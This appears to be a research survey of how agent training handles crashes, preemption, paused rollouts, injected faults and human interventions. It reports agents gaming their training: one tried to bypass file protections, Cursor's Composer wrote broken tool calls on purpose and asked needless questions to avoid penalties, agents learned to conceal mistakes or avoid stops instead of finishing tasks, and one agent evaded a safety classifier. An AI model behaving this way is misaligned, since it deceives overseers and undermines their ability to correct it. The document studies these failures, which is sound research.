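Deciding whether to discard a crashed rollout or score it as a failure requires knowing whether the agent caused the crash. An agent can't be responsible for a sandbox that fails before the agent runs its first command. For later crashes, a developer could rerun the last command in a new sandbox and see whether it fails again. That would identify a search that crashed the kernel, but it might miss a command that failed only because the machine was already short of memory.

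Some crashes are by-products of cheating. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to read the protected material by using a low-level operation to swap it into a file it was allowed to open. This corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. Discarding this attempt as an infrastructure failure would let the agent try to cheat without penalty.

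A crash caused by one agent can also interrupt others. Containers on the same machine can share a kernel, and if an agent crashes that kernel, every container that depends on it fails. On one sampled day, a single DeepSeek machine held as many as 1,048 containers. The crash is behavior-contingent for the agent that caused it but exogenous for the others, which could not have prevented it. DeepSeek also runs some tasks in small virtual machines that each have their own kernel, so this kind of crash there affects only the agent that caused it.

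## Paused, preempted and partial rollouts

Large training runs also pause agents on purpose. The pause can come in the middle of a sentence, and the agent may resume hours later on a different machine with updated weights. If the system handles this well, the pause doesn't change the average reward for the attempt.

### Why training runs suspend agents

Slow attempts are one cause. In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the training program waits for every attempt in a batch to finish before it updates the model, so a few slow agents can leave expensive processors idle. Du and colleagues measured these delays in a job that screened tasks for difficulty. The slowest 10% of attempts accounted for 24.5% of the total working time. The job stalled 31 times waiting for the last attempts in a batch. The median wait was 38.7 minutes, and the longest was more than two hours.

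Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting agents keep working while the training program updates the model on finished attempts. Du and colleagues' asynchronous run completed seven updates in 7.5 hours, while their synchronous run completed three. Faster processors explain part of the gap, but after correcting for them, Du and colleagues estimate 1.0 hour per update for asynchronous training and 1.9 hours for synchronous training.

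The drawback is that the model changes while agents are mid-task. If new weights arrive once an hour and attempts average 15 minutes, about a quarter of attempts will be under way when the weights change. A 53-minute attempt has an almost 90% chance of spanning a weight change. These rough estimates, which are based on Du and colleagues' timings rather than reported rates, suggest that weight changes interrupt far more attempts than crashes and timeouts do in the same system.

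More urgent jobs can also preempt rollouts. Cloud providers also sell spare machines at discounts of up to 90%, but can take them back at any moment. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that uses these machines to generate the model's answers.

### How a partial rollout works

A partial rollout is an unfinished attempt that the system saves and continues later, often with an updated version of the model. *KV4-RL* (2026), a paper on speeding up asynchronous training, cites 2025 work by the Kimi team, the developers of the model Kimi k1.5, as an example of carrying unfinished responses across updates. AReaL, a training system from the same year, interrupts generation whenever new weights arrive. The procedure has four steps:

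1. The system stops the model between two tokens.
2. It saves the text written so far. It may also save the key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate calculations on that text and lets it write the next token without processing everything again.
3. It loads the new weights.
4. The updated model continues from the next token.

In the login task, one version of the model might search the code for "password" and write half of the fix before the next version finishes it. The text doesn't show where the weights changed.

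Systems differ in what they do with the cache. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AReaL discards it and reprocesses the text with the new weights. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes keeping the cache, which is faster but means the new weights rely partly on the old weights' calculations. The scheduler in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) reprocesses the text only when it cannot reuse the saved state. The *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline* system avoids this choice by letting each machine finish its current small batch before loading new weights.

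A response written by an older version also complicates the update, which normally assumes that the current model wrote the text. The Motif developers correct for this by recording the probability that the old version gave to each token $y_t$, and multiplying the token's effect on the update by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid \text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{earlier text})}.$$

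A token counts double if its probability was 10% when the old version wrote it and is 20% now. The developers keep this weight between 0.2 and 5 so that a few unusual tokens cannot dominate the update. AReaL uses a variant of PPO that tracks the version that wrote the text separately from the version that anchors the update. It also limits how stale attempts can become by holding back new ones. None of these corrections treats an interruption as a failure.

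### DeepSeek's preemptible agents

DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of how a large laboratory pauses its agents. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that the scheduler for the company's processors may preempt any running task at any time. Hardware failures are also common.

The system that generates text for training therefore logs each token as soon as the model produces it. When the system is preempted, it pauses generation and saves the key-value cache of each unfinished response. Later it loads the log and the cache and continues from the next token. A serious hardware failure can destroy the cache, but the log survives, so the model can rebuild the cache by processing the logged text again and then continue the same response.

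An agent also needs its sandbox and its harness. DeepSeek's sandboxes run on separate machines, so they survived preemptions, but in earlier versions of the training system the harness ran alongside the model and was lost when the model was preempted. To make recovery possible, the sandbox platform logged every command and its result. When the restarted job reached a command that had already run, the platform returned the recorded result, which avoided the side effects of running the command twice.

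Huang and colleagues changed this arrangement for DeepSeek-V4.1. The harness now runs in its own sandbox, with a second container to manage it, and both are on machines that the scheduler cannot take away. A preemption removes only the model and the training program. When they return, they reconnect to the waiting agents without having to reconstruct what the agents had done.

When a job is preempted, its waiting sandboxes still occupy memory, so the training program sends the platform a request to pause them all. For an ordinary container, the platform freezes every process and moves much of its memory to slower storage. For a small virtual machine, it saves a snapshot of the memory and running state, shuts the machine down, and later restores the snapshot. The next command sent to a paused sandbox wakes it automatically. A job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, so one preemption could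 pause thousands of agents at once.

DeepSeek uses a similar mechanism to update the model's weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the system stops all unfinished responses almost immediately once it has collected enough data for an update. It later resumes them from the same token under the new weights, using the saved cache. A slow attempt could be paused several times before it finishes.

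### Why restarting favors short answers

The V4 report warns that throwing away an unfinished response and having the model write a new one, though simpler, is mathematically incorrect because it biases training toward short responses. Long responses take more time to write, so they are more likely to be interrupted, and each restart gives the model another chance to write a short one.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write a short answer or a long one, and that short answers finish with probability 0.9 and long ones with probability 0.6. Out of 100 answers, 45 short ones and 30 long ones finish on average, so 60% of the completed answers are short. Restarting the other 25 doesn't restore the balance, because the new answers are again half short and half long and finish at the same rates. However many rounds it takes to complete all 100, on average 60 will be short and 40 long.

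If the system saves and resumes every answer, the split stays at 50–50. DeepSeek notes that restarting would also be unbiased if the model reproduced the same answer, which is possible when generation is deterministic and reuses the same random seed. The system would then regenerate each long answer until it finished without interruption, which would take 1.67 tries on average. DeepSeek prefers the log because it avoids generating the same text again.

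A biased sample does not always bias what the model learns. If every answer is correct, all the advantages are zero and the surplus of short answers has no effect. But suppose the model writes a short correct answer 25% of the time, a long correct one 25% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Correct answers survive at the same rates as before, and wrong ones survive with probability 0.75. The mean reward is 0.5 under both treatments, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.5. Multiplying this by how often each kind of answer appears gives its total reinforcement:

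| Answer | Share if resumed | Share if restarted | Total push if resumed | Total push if restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 25% | 30% | +0.125 | +0.150 |
| Long and correct | 25% | 20% | +0.125 | +0.100 |
| Wrong | 50% | 50% | −0.250 | −0.250 |

With restarts, training reinforces the short answer 50% more than an equally good long one, even though no answer was penalized for being interrupted. For an agent, the long answer might be a repair that it tested thoroughly before submitting. But if long answers were correct more often, that could outweigh the bias.

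DeepSeek uses the same text-generation system in V4's final training stage, in which the model imitates more than ten specialized models, much as Nemotron 3 Ultra did. Restarts at that stage would still give the model more practice at short responses than at long ones.

### Discarding unfinished work

Some developers discard the attempts that are under way when the weights change. Zhang and colleagues load new weights after every three updates in their first training stage and every two in the second, and discard all unfinished attempts each time. This ensures that each attempt they train on comes entirely from one version of the model.

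In the second stage, the system works on up to 40 tasks at once with eight attempts at each, so a weight change could discard as many as 320 attempts, compared with the 512 the system trains on between weight changes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many attempts they lose, but the number is probably lower than 320, because the system stops handing out tasks when enough finished groups are waiting.

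Discarding an attempt and moving on to another task creates a bias against slow attempts, much as restarting does. If weights changed every hour and attempts started at random moments, a 15-minute attempt would finish before the next change 75% of the time, and a 53-minute attempt only about 12% of the time. The system also has other rules that work against slow attempts. In the second stage, it trains first on groups from the newest version of the model, and when the queue of finished groups is full, it deletes the oldest ones.

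The bug-fixing attempts in Zhang and colleagues' study grew longer during training despite these rules, though they might have grown more without them.

When Zhang and colleagues resume training from a saved checkpoint, pending tasks start again from the beginning, the kind of restart DeepSeek warns about. A few such restarts in a long run would matter little, but the bias would be much larger if the cluster preempted the job every few hours.

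Zhipu AI took a middle course when it trained GLM-5. Its system records every version of the model that contributed to an attempt and compares the oldest, $w_0$, with the current version, $w'$. It discards the attempt if

$$w' - w_0 > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a limit that the developers choose. Suppose the limit is 3 and an attempt began under version 10. The system can still use it at version 13, but not at version 14. An attempt can therefore survive several weight changes, and the rule removes only those that take very long or wait too long for an update. Motif's developers set a stricter limit of one update.

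### Recovering it

Du and colleagues continue unfinished attempts after the model's weights change, but allow an attempt to be at most one version out of date. They keep an interrupted attempt only if they have an exact record of the tokens written before the interruption. Otherwise, training might adjust the probability of text that the model never wrote.

Wu and colleagues never drop a response because of a preemption. Each machine sends its tokens to a central manager as the model writes them. If the machine disappears, the manager sends the prompt and the partial response to another machine, which processes them once and continues the response. Training is synchronous, so the weights stay the same throughout the response. The system also creates handovers deliberately. At the start of each update cycle, the training machines write responses for a limited time, then pass the unfinished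 ones to the cheap machines and begin training.

Wu and colleagues tested recovery by shutting down three of six machines at once. When they did this 100 seconds into a cycle, moving the responses caused 33% less delay than restarting them. At 200 seconds, when there was more work to lose, moving them caused 76% less delay.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preemptible machines and on reserved ones, and the two reward curves closely matched. This is evidence that preemption need not change what a model learns, but the model was writing single answers to mathematics problems. An agent also has a sandbox, so the system has more to restore and more can go wrong.

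### How often machines disappear

Published preemption rates are scarce. Huang and colleagues describe preemptions of DeepSeek's training jobs as routine but give no number. Wu and colleagues provide better figures because they replayed three two-hour periods from a record of when cheap cloud machines had actually been available. The last two columns are estimates based on their counts, assuming that preemptions occur at random and that an agent's model stays on one machine for the whole attempt.

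| Period | Average number of machines | Preemptions in two hours | Average time before a machine disappears | Chance of interrupting a 15-minute attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.53 | 8 | 1.6 hours | 14% |
| B | 4.58 | 9 | 1.0 hour | 22% |
| C | 6.06 | 2 | 6.1 hours | 4% |

The fivefold difference between the best and worst periods shows how much the rate depends on demand from other customers. Rates in a company's own cluster could be different, since they depend on how often the company has more urgent work. But if these figures are even roughly typical of cheap cloud machines, a system that scored preempted attempts as failures would corrupt a large share of its rewards. This may be why developers who rely on preemptible machines have put so much effort into recovery.

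### Whether an agent could notice a pause

None of these developers reports a model noticing that it had been paused, so whether a model can notice has to be inferred from how the pauses work. The text in the model's context is the same before and after a pause, and the model has no separate way to detect time passing between two tokens.

The sandbox is more likely to reveal the pause. Freezing a container stops its processes but not the host machine's clock. If an agent checked the time before and after a two-hour pause, it would see a two-hour gap where it expected a few seconds. It might see the same gap in a server's log or in file modification times. A virtual machine restored from a snapshot may instead show the old time until something corrects its clock. A pause could also break a network connection or let a temporary password expire.

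An agent that noticed such a gap would still not know the cause, because a slow command or an overloaded machine could produce the same gap. Coding agents also rarely have a reason to check the time. A change of weights would be even harder to detect because it can happen without any visible delay.

### What pauses can teach

A pause that ends with an exact recovery, like a crash followed by a full restore, does not lower the agent's reward on average, so it creates no incentive to shorten attempts or prevent pauses. The agent also has little influence over pauses, because preemptions depend on other jobs and weight changes depend mostly on when other attempts finish.

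Frequent pauses are also unlikely to teach an agent to accept being stopped, because an agent that doesn't know it was paused cannot learn that pauses are harmless.

Mistakes in handling a pause can still create pressure on the agent to work faster. Restarting or discarding interrupted attempts does this by removing long attempts from the data. Time limits could do it more directly. If a two-hour pause counted toward a one-hour limit, the attempt would time out as soon as it resumed, and a system that scores timeouts as zero would penalize the agent for the pause. To prevent this, the system has to stop the attempt's clock along with its processes.

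Developers can check for these biases by comparing the attempts that reached the update with all the attempts they started. If those that reached the update are noticeably shorter, interruptions may be selecting for speed, even if no interrupted attempt received a penalty.

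## Deliberate interference and human intervention

Most of the interruptions described so far are side effects of running a large training system. People can also interfere on purpose, by stopping an agent that is going wrong or by breaking a tool to see how the agent responds. Human stops are rare in sandbox training because software builds the tasks, runs the attempts and scores the results. This automation also makes artificial faults easy to add, and several developers now train agents with them.

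### Environments built by agents

Huang and colleagues say it is impractical to build all the environments that agent training needs by hand. At DeepSeek, agents build them. An agent sets up a task in a sandbox and saves a snapshot of the disk, which the platform can later restore as a new sandbox. Researchers write the rules that environments have to follow and maintain a system that checks the results.

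The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes AutoBuilder, a pipeline that turns real code repositories into environments. A build agent identifies a program's dependencies and writes a script that installs them and runs the tests. A verification agent runs the script in a separate sandbox and reads the detailed test results, since a command can report success without having run the right tests. It accepts the environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and give the same results on every run. Otherwise, the build agent receives the errors and tries again. Templates and a library of past solutions helped raise the success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%, and the pipeline has produced over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

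Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on more than 10,000 software environments, which an automated pipeline built from real bug reports and their fixes. For terminal tasks, *GLM-5* describes one agent that builds each task and another that improves it using criteria written by people. In a version that starts from web pages, the agent that writes a task also runs the automatic checks on it and revises it until it passes.

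Software also often decides which tasks to keep. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of such pipelines, describes a project that has a strong model attempt each task 16 times and drops the tasks the model never solves. According to the overview, this removes about half of the tasks that build successfully. People set the standards in these pipelines but don't need to look at most of the tasks, let alone the attempts.

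### How many attempts people could watch

A rough calculation suggests that people could watch only a small fraction of the attempts on a large platform. One unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. If each sandbox holds a single 15-minute attempt, the average length in Du and colleagues' system, that makes 750,000 hours of agent activity a day. Someone who watches one attempt at a time for eight hours sees 32, so watching everything would take about 94,000 people. A team of 100 would see 3,200 attempts, or about 0.1%. If they stopped one in twenty of those, they would interrupt 160 of the 3 million attempts.

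The platform also runs evaluations, environment building and short function calls, so many of its sandboxes hold no training attempt. But even if only one in ten sandboxes holds one, the same team would see about 1% of attempts. Software that flagged suspicious behavior would let the team stop more of the attempts that matter, though a developer could also have the software stop them automatically.

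People can review far more attempts by reading the records afterward, but by then it is too late to interrupt them. The KAT-Coder developers study samples of finished attempts to find recurring bad habits, such as skipping the relevant tests after a fix. People also label past attempts to train a second model, which then evaluates new ones. Its evaluation can change an attempt's reward but does not end the attempt early.

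### Faults added on purpose

Although the KAT-Coder developers worked hard to remove accidental faults from their sandboxes, they also inject faults when generating training data. These include missing or mismatched dependencies, commands that fail temporarily, truncated output and noisy logs. They want the model to keep diagnosing the problem instead of stopping at the first error. The faults make an attempt harder but don't end it or break the final tests, so an agent that gets past them can still succeed.

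*PALADIN* (2025) describes adding faults to recordings of tool use rather than to live attempts. The software cuts a recording at the point of failure, and GPT-5 writes a recovery from there. Another model learns from the resulting example, so no attempt loses reward because of the fault.

In reinforcement learning, a fault can reduce the agent's reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tool calls failed at random during training and returned a message that the tool was unavailable. Low failure rates hardly changed the final success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 10% rate slowed learning and made it less stable. At that rate, an attempt with ten tool calls has a 65% chance of at least one failure.

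In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train customer-service agents with tools that fail or return bad data on up to 40% of calls, with at most five faults per attempt. At 40%, over 99% of attempts with ten calls would contain a fault. Six of the nine fault types, including timeouts and rejected credentials, prevent the call from running. The other three silently alter the result, for example by returning an outdated value.

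Chen and colleagues also control whether the agent can still complete the task. In some attempts, retrying the same tool can work. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent has to get the same information another way. In the rest, every route is blocked, and the right response is to stop trying and escalate the problem. These attempts still continue, so the agent has to recognize for itself that it can't finish.

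The reward favors recovery. A completed task earns up to 1, minus 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth. An incomplete task earns at most 0.3 for partial progress, and making the same call four or more times reduces the reward to zero. Correct escalation earns nothing extra, because Chen and colleagues worried that rewarding it would encourage agents to give up too early. They instead teach escalation through written instructions and practice with impossible tasks.

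After training, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 26.4% of new retail tasks that included faults, up from 20.1%. With a written summary of which tools could replace others and which recoveries had tended to work, the trained model completed 40.8% and the untrained model 36.9%. Chen and colleagues also supplied this summary during training because the untrained model rarely recovered on its own and so had few successes to learn from.

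These faults may be more relevant to shutdown than their mildness suggests. An agent trained on blocked tools learns to keep going by another route, which is useful when a server is down but not when someone has blocked the tool on purpose. A rejected credential could have either cause, and it was among the faults for which reinforcement learning added most to the gains from the written summary. The experiment did not test whether agents trained in this way also work around deliberate restrictions.

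### Simulated users who change the task

Some agents train with another language model playing the user. In Chen and colleagues' retail tasks, a 235-billion-parameter model plays the customer, whose intentions change in 279 of the 1,339 tasks (21%). The agent has to adapt to the new request within the same attempt and can lose reward if it continues with the old one, so training should encourage it to accept the correction.

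A simulated user can also make mistakes, such as giving the agent wrong information. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* mentions masking attempts that fail because of such mistakes, much as other developers mask crashes.

Two other projects use interruptions to test agents rather than train them. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a web agent first completes a request without interruption. The software then replays the agent's actions up to a chosen point, such as halfway, and inserts a message that changes the request. The agent has to continue from there, and in some tests the user interrupts several times. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) covers agents that navigate a physical or simulated space. They have to pause their task, carry out a new one, and then resume the original from wherever they are.

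| Work | Deliberate event | Does it end the attempt? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Failed commands, missing dependencies, truncated output | No | Training |
| *PALADIN* | Tool errors in recordings | No, GPT-5 writes a continuation | Training |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* | Unavailable tools | No | Training |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool errors, bad data, blocked tools | No, but some tasks become impossible | Training and testing |
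| Chen and colleagues | Customers who change their request | No | Training and testing |
| *When Users Change Their Mind* | Changed request partway through | No | Testing |
| *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* | A new task that has to come first | No, but it suspends the original task | Testing |

Developers have reason to prefer faults that leave the attempt running, because they want to teach the agent to recover and it can't practice recovering once the attempt is over.

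### Human takeovers as negative reward

Human intervention is common in robot training. One person may supervise a single robot arm for an hour, and a mistake can break something. Developers often use the interventions as information about what the robot did wrong.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats each human takeover as a punishment. A person watches the robot, takes control when it goes wrong, and may guide it for a few steps before handing control back. The robot's last action before the takeover receives a reward of −1, and everything else, including completing the task, receives 0.

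Luo and colleagues explain the idea with a self-driving car whose safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that only copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, whereas one that learned to avoid the takeover could stay out of such situations.

With a person supervising, a real robot arm using the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. It succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

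In simulations, the results depended heavily on when the supervisor stepped in. One simulated supervisor took over about 95% of the time when the robot's action was clearly worse than the supervisor's own, and about 5% of the time otherwise. Another took over at random. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert.

| Simulated robot | Takeovers that respond to bad actions | Random takeovers |
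|---|---|---|
| Hand that turns a pen | 78 | 35 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 |
| One-legged hopper | 109 | 91 |

The random takeovers do not depend on the robot's behavior, so the robot cannot learn from the penalty which actions to avoid. The hopper still did well with them, probably because it also learned from some initial data and from the supervisor's own actions. But in all three tasks, the robot learned more when its behavior affected the takeovers.

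Related methods try to predict when a person will intervene. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier navigation robot, by Gregory Kahn and others, that learned to predict where its user would disengage it and avoided those places. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot hand, which learns to estimate the probability of a human takeover and treats that probability as a sign of risk.

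*UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a penalty for human interventions from the task reward. It calls their timing in existing systems exogenous because the operator decides when to step in. This report classifies them as behavior-contingent, since the operator is reacting to what the robot does. *UniIntervene* has a second AI system intervene instead. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), does the same and keeps human takeover as a fallback, so automation is starting to replace the human supervisor in robotics as well.

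Unlike methods that treat a takeover as bad, *Q-OIL* (2026) gives the robot a bonus when a person takes over, on the theory that the person is showing it something worth exploring. A simple bonus could teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone would take over. *Q-OIL* prevents the bonus from spreading to situations where nobody intervened, which should reduce that risk. The bonus also matters less as interventions become rarer.

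### Two ways to be stopped less often

An agent that loses reward when a person stops it can increase its reward by making fewer mistakes, or by making its mistakes less likely to lead to a stop. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of its attempts, and a supervisor notices and stops half of those. Each stop reduces the reward by 1. The table shows the agent's average reward if it halves its mistakes and if it halves the supervisor's chance of noticing them. The second column adds a reward of 1 for correct work. The third adds a reward of 1 for any attempt that nobody stops, as a weak verifier might.

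| Agent's behavior | Penalty only | Penalty plus accurate task reward | Penalty plus weak task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Half as many mistakes | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistakes half as likely to be noticed | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If the reward counts only stops, better work and better concealment raise it equally. With an accurate task reward, better work gains three times as much as concealment (0.15 compared with 0.05), but concealment still raises the reward. With the weak verifier, the two gains are equal again. Which behavior the agent learns then depends on which is easier to discover, and avoiding mistakes is often harder.

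In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land, with a supervisor that pressed an emergency stop if the craft descended too fast near the ground. Unlike a takeover, the emergency stop ended the attempt. The craft, trained with Luo and colleagues' method, received no reward for landing, so it learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, which was easier than landing.

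Pronovost and colleagues explain this result by looking at which behaviors escape intervention. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for behavior that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a)\big],$$

averaged over the situations the agent encounters. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best behavior reaches the minimum. If the supervisor stops one specific mistake, any behavior that avoids that mistake does equally well, including doing nothing useful. Among these behaviors, Luo and colleagues' method in effect favors the most random.

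As a remedy, Pronovost and colleagues add a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the agent that already knows something about the task. At each step, the agent receives

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the earlier version's behavior, $\pi$ is the new behavior, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between them, and $\omega$ sets how much that difference matters. With this change, the craft learned to land. It also coped better when the emergency stop came a few steps late, as a person's often would. But the earlier version has to contain useful knowledge. When Pronovost and colleagues started from one that had learned only from interventions, its success rate stayed at nearly 50%.

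All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated, and the craft could not disable the emergency stop. The result is evidence that an agent may learn to avoid interventions without doing its job, but it is not evidence that an agent will try to disable the mechanism that stops it. Language-model agents usually have a task reward and start with a lot of relevant knowledge, so they are less likely to learn to do nothing, but they can still learn to avoid the parts of a task that tend to get them penalized.

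### Training on live users

Coding products are an exception to the calculation about supervision because each session can have its own human supervisor. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer models partly on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions.

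Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated environments. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), one of the project's main lessons is that training should closely match the finished product. Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part to simulate, which is why they train on real users.

The live training improved Composer 1.5 by several measures. In a comparison tested on users, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. These reactions usually come after the agent has finished its turn, so they resemble a verifier's score more than an interruption. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether pressing the stop button counts against the model.

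Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. One exploited a weakness of masking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model wrote an invalid tool call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer began to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by scoring the broken calls as failures.

Composer's other method was to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to spot than a broken call because asking is sometimes the right thing to do. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the model would have made far fewer edits.

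Learning to avoid rejection can also improve a model. Cursor trained an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users would accept about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model seems to have dropped mostly suggestions that people didn't want.

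Other developers can now try this kind of training. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software that collects users' decisions to accept or reject an agent's work, converts them into rewards, and sends updated weights back to the live agent.

Live users may supervise agents less closely as the work gets longer. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Users would then more often judge finished work and have fewer chances to stop an agent partway through.

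## Agents that pause, stall or extend their own time

An agent can make an interruption less likely by working faster or making fewer mistakes. Some programs can do so more directly, by changing when the attempt ends. The clearest examples come from video games, where a player can pause, wait or die during ordinary play.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games without knowing their rules. It derives a score from a short recording of Murphy playing, then searches for button presses that raise that score. The program is real, although the paper appeared at a joke conference.

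The console has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually keep values such as the player's position and score at fixed locations in it. Murphy assumed that winning means increasing some of these values. The program looks for ordered lists of memory locations whose values tended to rise during the recording. Earlier locations take priority, like the digits of a number. Going from level 1-4 to level 2-1 in Super Mario Bros. counts as progress because the first number rises, even though the second falls. The program builds many such lists and gives more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording.

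To choose a move, the program runs the game in an emulator, which can save the game and return to it later. It keeps 40 possible sequences of button presses, each 50 to 800 frames long (roughly 1 to 13 seconds of play). It takes the first 10 frames of each sequence, tries each of these openings with all 40 continuations, and commits to the most promising opening. Choosing 10 frames, or a sixth of a second of play, can therefore take about 1,600 trial runs.

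In Tetris, this score is a poor guide. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program seems to stack pieces as soon as it can, and it never completes a line. Just before the next piece would end the game, it pauses and stays paused. It could do this because it builds its moves from fragments of the recording, in which Murphy had pressed the start button to get through the opening menus. The same button pauses the game.

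The program paused in a similar way in another game, Bubble Bobble. Murphy thinks a paused game probably looks like modest progress to the program, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising. It once paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, while it searched through possible futures, then resumed when it found a good one and killed three monsters. In Tetris, it had stacked the pieces so badly that there was probably no good future to find.

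The program found the pause by looking ahead. It adjusts its preferences among button sequences as it plays, but it was not trained by reinforcement learning and did not need to lose at Tetris repeatedly before it paused. The case is therefore closer to Russell's argument about fetching coffee than to the warehouse robot that learns to stay indoors.

The program also had no general tendency to survive. In one level of Super Mario Bros., it jumped straight into a pit. Murphy thinks this was the best option by the program's own score, because dying set Mario back only one screen and the score did not count lives. He was reluctant to ban the start button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

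### The agent that died for points

In the racing game Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that agents trained by reinforcement learning often learn to die at a precise moment, which makes them repeat part of the first level. They earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

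Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every death on the first level. For 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent play, blocked moves that would have killed it, and penalized it for attempting them. An image classifier trained on these decisions then took over.

The classifier blocked the usual trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The classifier was trained on few scenes like this, which is probably why it didn't block the move.

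| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Average time between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First classifier, after the agent found the new trick | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Classifier retrained on corrected examples | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

Correcting the examples took only 20 minutes. Unlike the Tetris program, this agent learned its behavior by trial and error, using a policy-gradient algorithm called A3C. It got past a safeguard without needing to understand it. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as effectively searching at random for situations that fool the classifier, and reward reinforced the one that worked.

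Cursor's Composer model similarly learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls kept the attempts out of training. In both cases, the agent gained by causing an event that its designers regarded as a failure.

### Waiting, hiding and refusing to play

Where designers end an episode affects how strongly an agent avoids that ending. Many Atari games give the player several lives. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) explains that if training treats each lost life as the end of an episode, the agent learns to avoid losing a life above all else, because it gets no credit for points earned afterward. The paper adds that it is hard to imagine a game where losing a life would be the best strategy. Road Runner comes close, because dying there is better than the nearby alternatives, but an agent that mastered the second level would do better still.

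*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defends time limits because an agent that never dies could otherwise play forever. Its example is the game Kangaroo, in which an agent can keep going around in a circle. It recommends a limit of 30 minutes, which also rewards agents for scoring quickly.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* discusses a clearer case of stalling, from a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. Getting the key completed the level and ended the game, so the agent could earn no further reward. The agent was trained on a learned reward that also gave credit for being close to success, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

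Suppose waiting earns a reward of $c$ per step, finishing earns $B$ once, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Waiting forever is worth more if

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} > B.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is worth 10, so the agent would stay on the ladder unless finishing earned more than 100 times the reward for one step of waiting.

Stalling alone does not prove that an agent is avoiding an ending. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent in the detective game Private Eye that moved back and forth below a suspect's window. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward gave credit for almost catching the suspect.

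Another agent avoided losses by not playing. *Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes a program that learned the card game Lerpa by updating its estimates of how well each choice would turn out. It soon found that it was losing chips and stopped entering hands. *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa* (2007) adds that after about forty hands the program tried a few more, did badly, and stopped permanently. A player that sits out gets no evidence that it could improve. The designers fixed this by forcing the program to play its first 200 hands, and it then beat opponents that played at random.

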